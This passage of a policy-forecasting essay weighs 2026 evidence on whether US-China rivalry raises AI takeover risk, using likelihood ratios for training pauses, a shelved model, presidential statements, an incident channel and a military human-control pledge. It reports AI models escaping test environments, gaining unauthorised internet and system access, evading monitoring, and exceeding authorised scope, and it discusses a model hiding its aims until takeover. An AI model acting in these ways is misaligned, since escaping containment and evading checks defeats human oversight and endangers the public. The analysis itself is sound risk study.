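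The questions also have to distinguish AI takeover from people using AI to kill one another, since war makes the second more likely almost by definition. Nobody will be able to check the forecasts in time to reward the best forecasters, because a takeover would probably end the forecasting too. Forecasters could first build a record on smaller events, such as whether a developer loses control of a model for more than a week. That would be better than having no record, though skill at predicting smaller events may not carry over to predicting takeover.

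If rivalry raises the risk mainly in peacetime, questions about war would also miss most of its effect. A useful question for the same forecasters would be how much the risk would change if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other's largest data centres.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

In 2026, leading developers paused some of their training and testing several times, which a simple model of a race makes unlikely. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, and that it moved resources to safety. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks. Anthropic said in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

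In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during those 11 days OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some of them moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October.

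OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

If that report is right, the shelved release is better evidence than the training pauses, because OpenAI gave up sales in response to its own tests. The pauses followed incidents that had already alarmed people outside the companies. After the attack on Hugging Face, a company might have paused just to protect itself from lawsuits and regulators, whether rivalry raised the risk or lowered it.

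But the decisions are much better evidence about commercial pressure than about pressure between states, because OpenAI had much less to lose to China than to its American competitors. Its two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. That was about 40% of OpenAI's lead if an American competitor was two months behind, and about 14% if China was still six months behind, as Wildeford and Delaney estimated in 2025. Both percentages overstate the loss, since OpenAI did not stop all its work in August. The ratio of 0.6 from the worked case might be fair for the claim that commercial competition makes developers careless. For the claim about states, a ratio of 0.9 seems more reasonable, counting the pauses and the shelved release together. A pause when a Chinese model was only weeks behind, and ministers knew it, would be a much harder test.

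OpenAI was also fairly open about its failures. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research said on 22 October that they had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, though the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Training resumed on 1 October, but the public did not learn of it until 23 October. OpenAI is a private company with customers to reassure. A military project might tell nobody about its failures, and outsiders would then be unable to tell whether it had had any.

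### Calls for a slower pace

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Three days after the essay, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't needed.

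The step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted slows them only a little. The other two could slow them a lot, and those depend on what everyone else does. This is how people behave in a trust dilemma, and it suggests that competition makes some executives go faster than they think wise. They may also have self-interested reasons, since a leading company gains if everyone agrees to stay where they are. The executives were mostly talking about one another, so the essay and the replies hardly bear on rivalry between states, and an evidence ratio of about 1 is fair.

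China does come up in arguments against slowing down. Rendall and colleagues quote an essay from August in which Zuckerberg stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that a pause by one country would hand China an enormous advantage. Roussel and colleagues report that it cited an announcement by Alibaba's chief executive of a path to superintelligence with over $53 billion of investment. The size of that investment is a reason to take the argument seriously. But a company that would profit from lighter regulation has a reason to mention China even if it isn't worried about China, so executives' statements about foreign rivals are poor evidence of the executives' motives.

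### Rules refused and rules accepted

The clearest sign in 2026 that rivalry between states reduces care came from the US president. At his September summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His remark that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" appeared in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November he was still against anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, although he added that "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* records. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI.)

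In September he gave the rivalry as his reason for refusing rules, as one would expect if rivalry raises the risk by keeping governments from stepping in. A ratio of only about 1.3 seems right, because a president who dislikes regulation might have refused anyway. His attitude to rules unrelated to the race would help separate the two explanations. If he also opposed limits on chatbots for children, China would probably not be his main reason. If he accepted those limits and refused only rules that slow the most advanced models, the ratio should go up.

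On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The accord provides almost no evidence so far, because it could have been signed by a government that wanted above all to win a race or by one that wanted careful development but disliked legislation. It would become informative if an auditor asked for a delay while a foreign rival was close and the company agreed.

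Restrictions on a rival shouldn't count as safety rules, even when officials adopt them for national security. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The change may slow Chinese AI, but it doesn't require any American developer to test for longer.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

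The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes an earlier meeting between American and Chinese officials, held in Switzerland in 2024, at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a technology as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks.

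This changed in the spring of 2026, when both governments became alarmed at how good Anthropic's model Mythos was at breaking into computer systems. Officials began to discuss an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, supported putting AI on the agenda and argued that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities and pose similar risks.

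The two governments announced the result at the September summit. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) both describe a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the Americans write "SI" where the Chinese write "AI". Matching commitments from both sides make it less likely that one of them was exaggerating. But Berkowitz points out that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

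A government must learn of an incident before it can report it to a rival. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that the US and China would each need to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Australia has already reported a case of such access, saying that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. A threshold that high would exclude a misaligned system that quietly copied itself without hurting anyone, even though early warning would be most valuable in that case.

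There was some progress in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 19 November, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). They met three days after the new chip rules, which China opposed. Export controls had dominated the 2024 talks, so it is mildly encouraging that the new rules didn't prevent this meeting.

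The channel is some evidence that rivals can prepare to share warnings, so it gets a ratio of 0.85. The ratio isn't lower because nobody has reported using the channel and because better relations don't seem to have produced it. If the Los Angeles Times is right, fear of a model led to it. Restraint and cooperation may therefore be most common when AI is most dangerous, and someone who only counted agreements could conclude that agreements cause danger. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US national security official, thought the limited results in September might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

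### A promise about military decisions

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He added that this had nothing to do with competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

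The wording would let one general approve the start of an operation in which AI then picked 5,000 targets, because a human would still have been involved in launching it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an enemy. A ratio of 0.95 may even be generous. The indicator to watch is whether officers still have time to refuse a year after the next crisis, which we can't learn from a promise made in a calm month.

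Four of these ratios bear on rivalry between states: 0.9 for the pauses and the shelved release, 1.3 for Trump's refusal, 0.85 for the channel and 0.95 for the military promise. If the four pieces of evidence are independent, they lower odds of 2 to 1 to about 1.9 to 1. With a ratio of 2 for Trump's refusal, the odds would instead rise to 2.9 to 1. The ratios are rough judgements, and the result depends more on how one interprets Trump's refusal than on what the companies did.

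### What the indicators could miss

We can't observe a 2026 in which the United States and China trusted each other. The nearest substitute is a change in their relations that has nothing to do with AI. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If the truce collapsed over farm exports and the two countries then stopped using the incident channel, that would be fairly good evidence that rivalry blocks warnings, because the dispute would not have started with a frightening AI model. If they kept using the channel, that would be evidence against this, though either result would be only one case.

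Years without a takeover are only weak evidence that rivalry doesn't raise the risk, and only people who survive can observe them. If rivalry doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the chance of getting through ten years without a takeover would be 82%, compared with 90% if the risk stayed at 1%. If the odds that rivalry doubles the risk started at 2 to 1, ten years without a takeover would lower them only to 1.8 to 1.

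A fast takeover would also make several of the indicators useless. If a system gained a decisive advantage in a week, nobody could check whether human review returned a year after a crisis, and there might be no smaller incidents to report beforehand. Testing times, safety rules, secrecy and forecasts would still be useful, because people can observe them before the dangerous system exists. But a system that behaved well until it could take over would pass its tests, and the figures would look normal until the takeover.

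For that threat model, governments would have to decide in advance what to do about a worrying figure, before anyone had data on enough releases to show that a rule was necessary. They could, for example, agree now to require 30 days of outside testing whenever the best American and Chinese models are within a month of each other.
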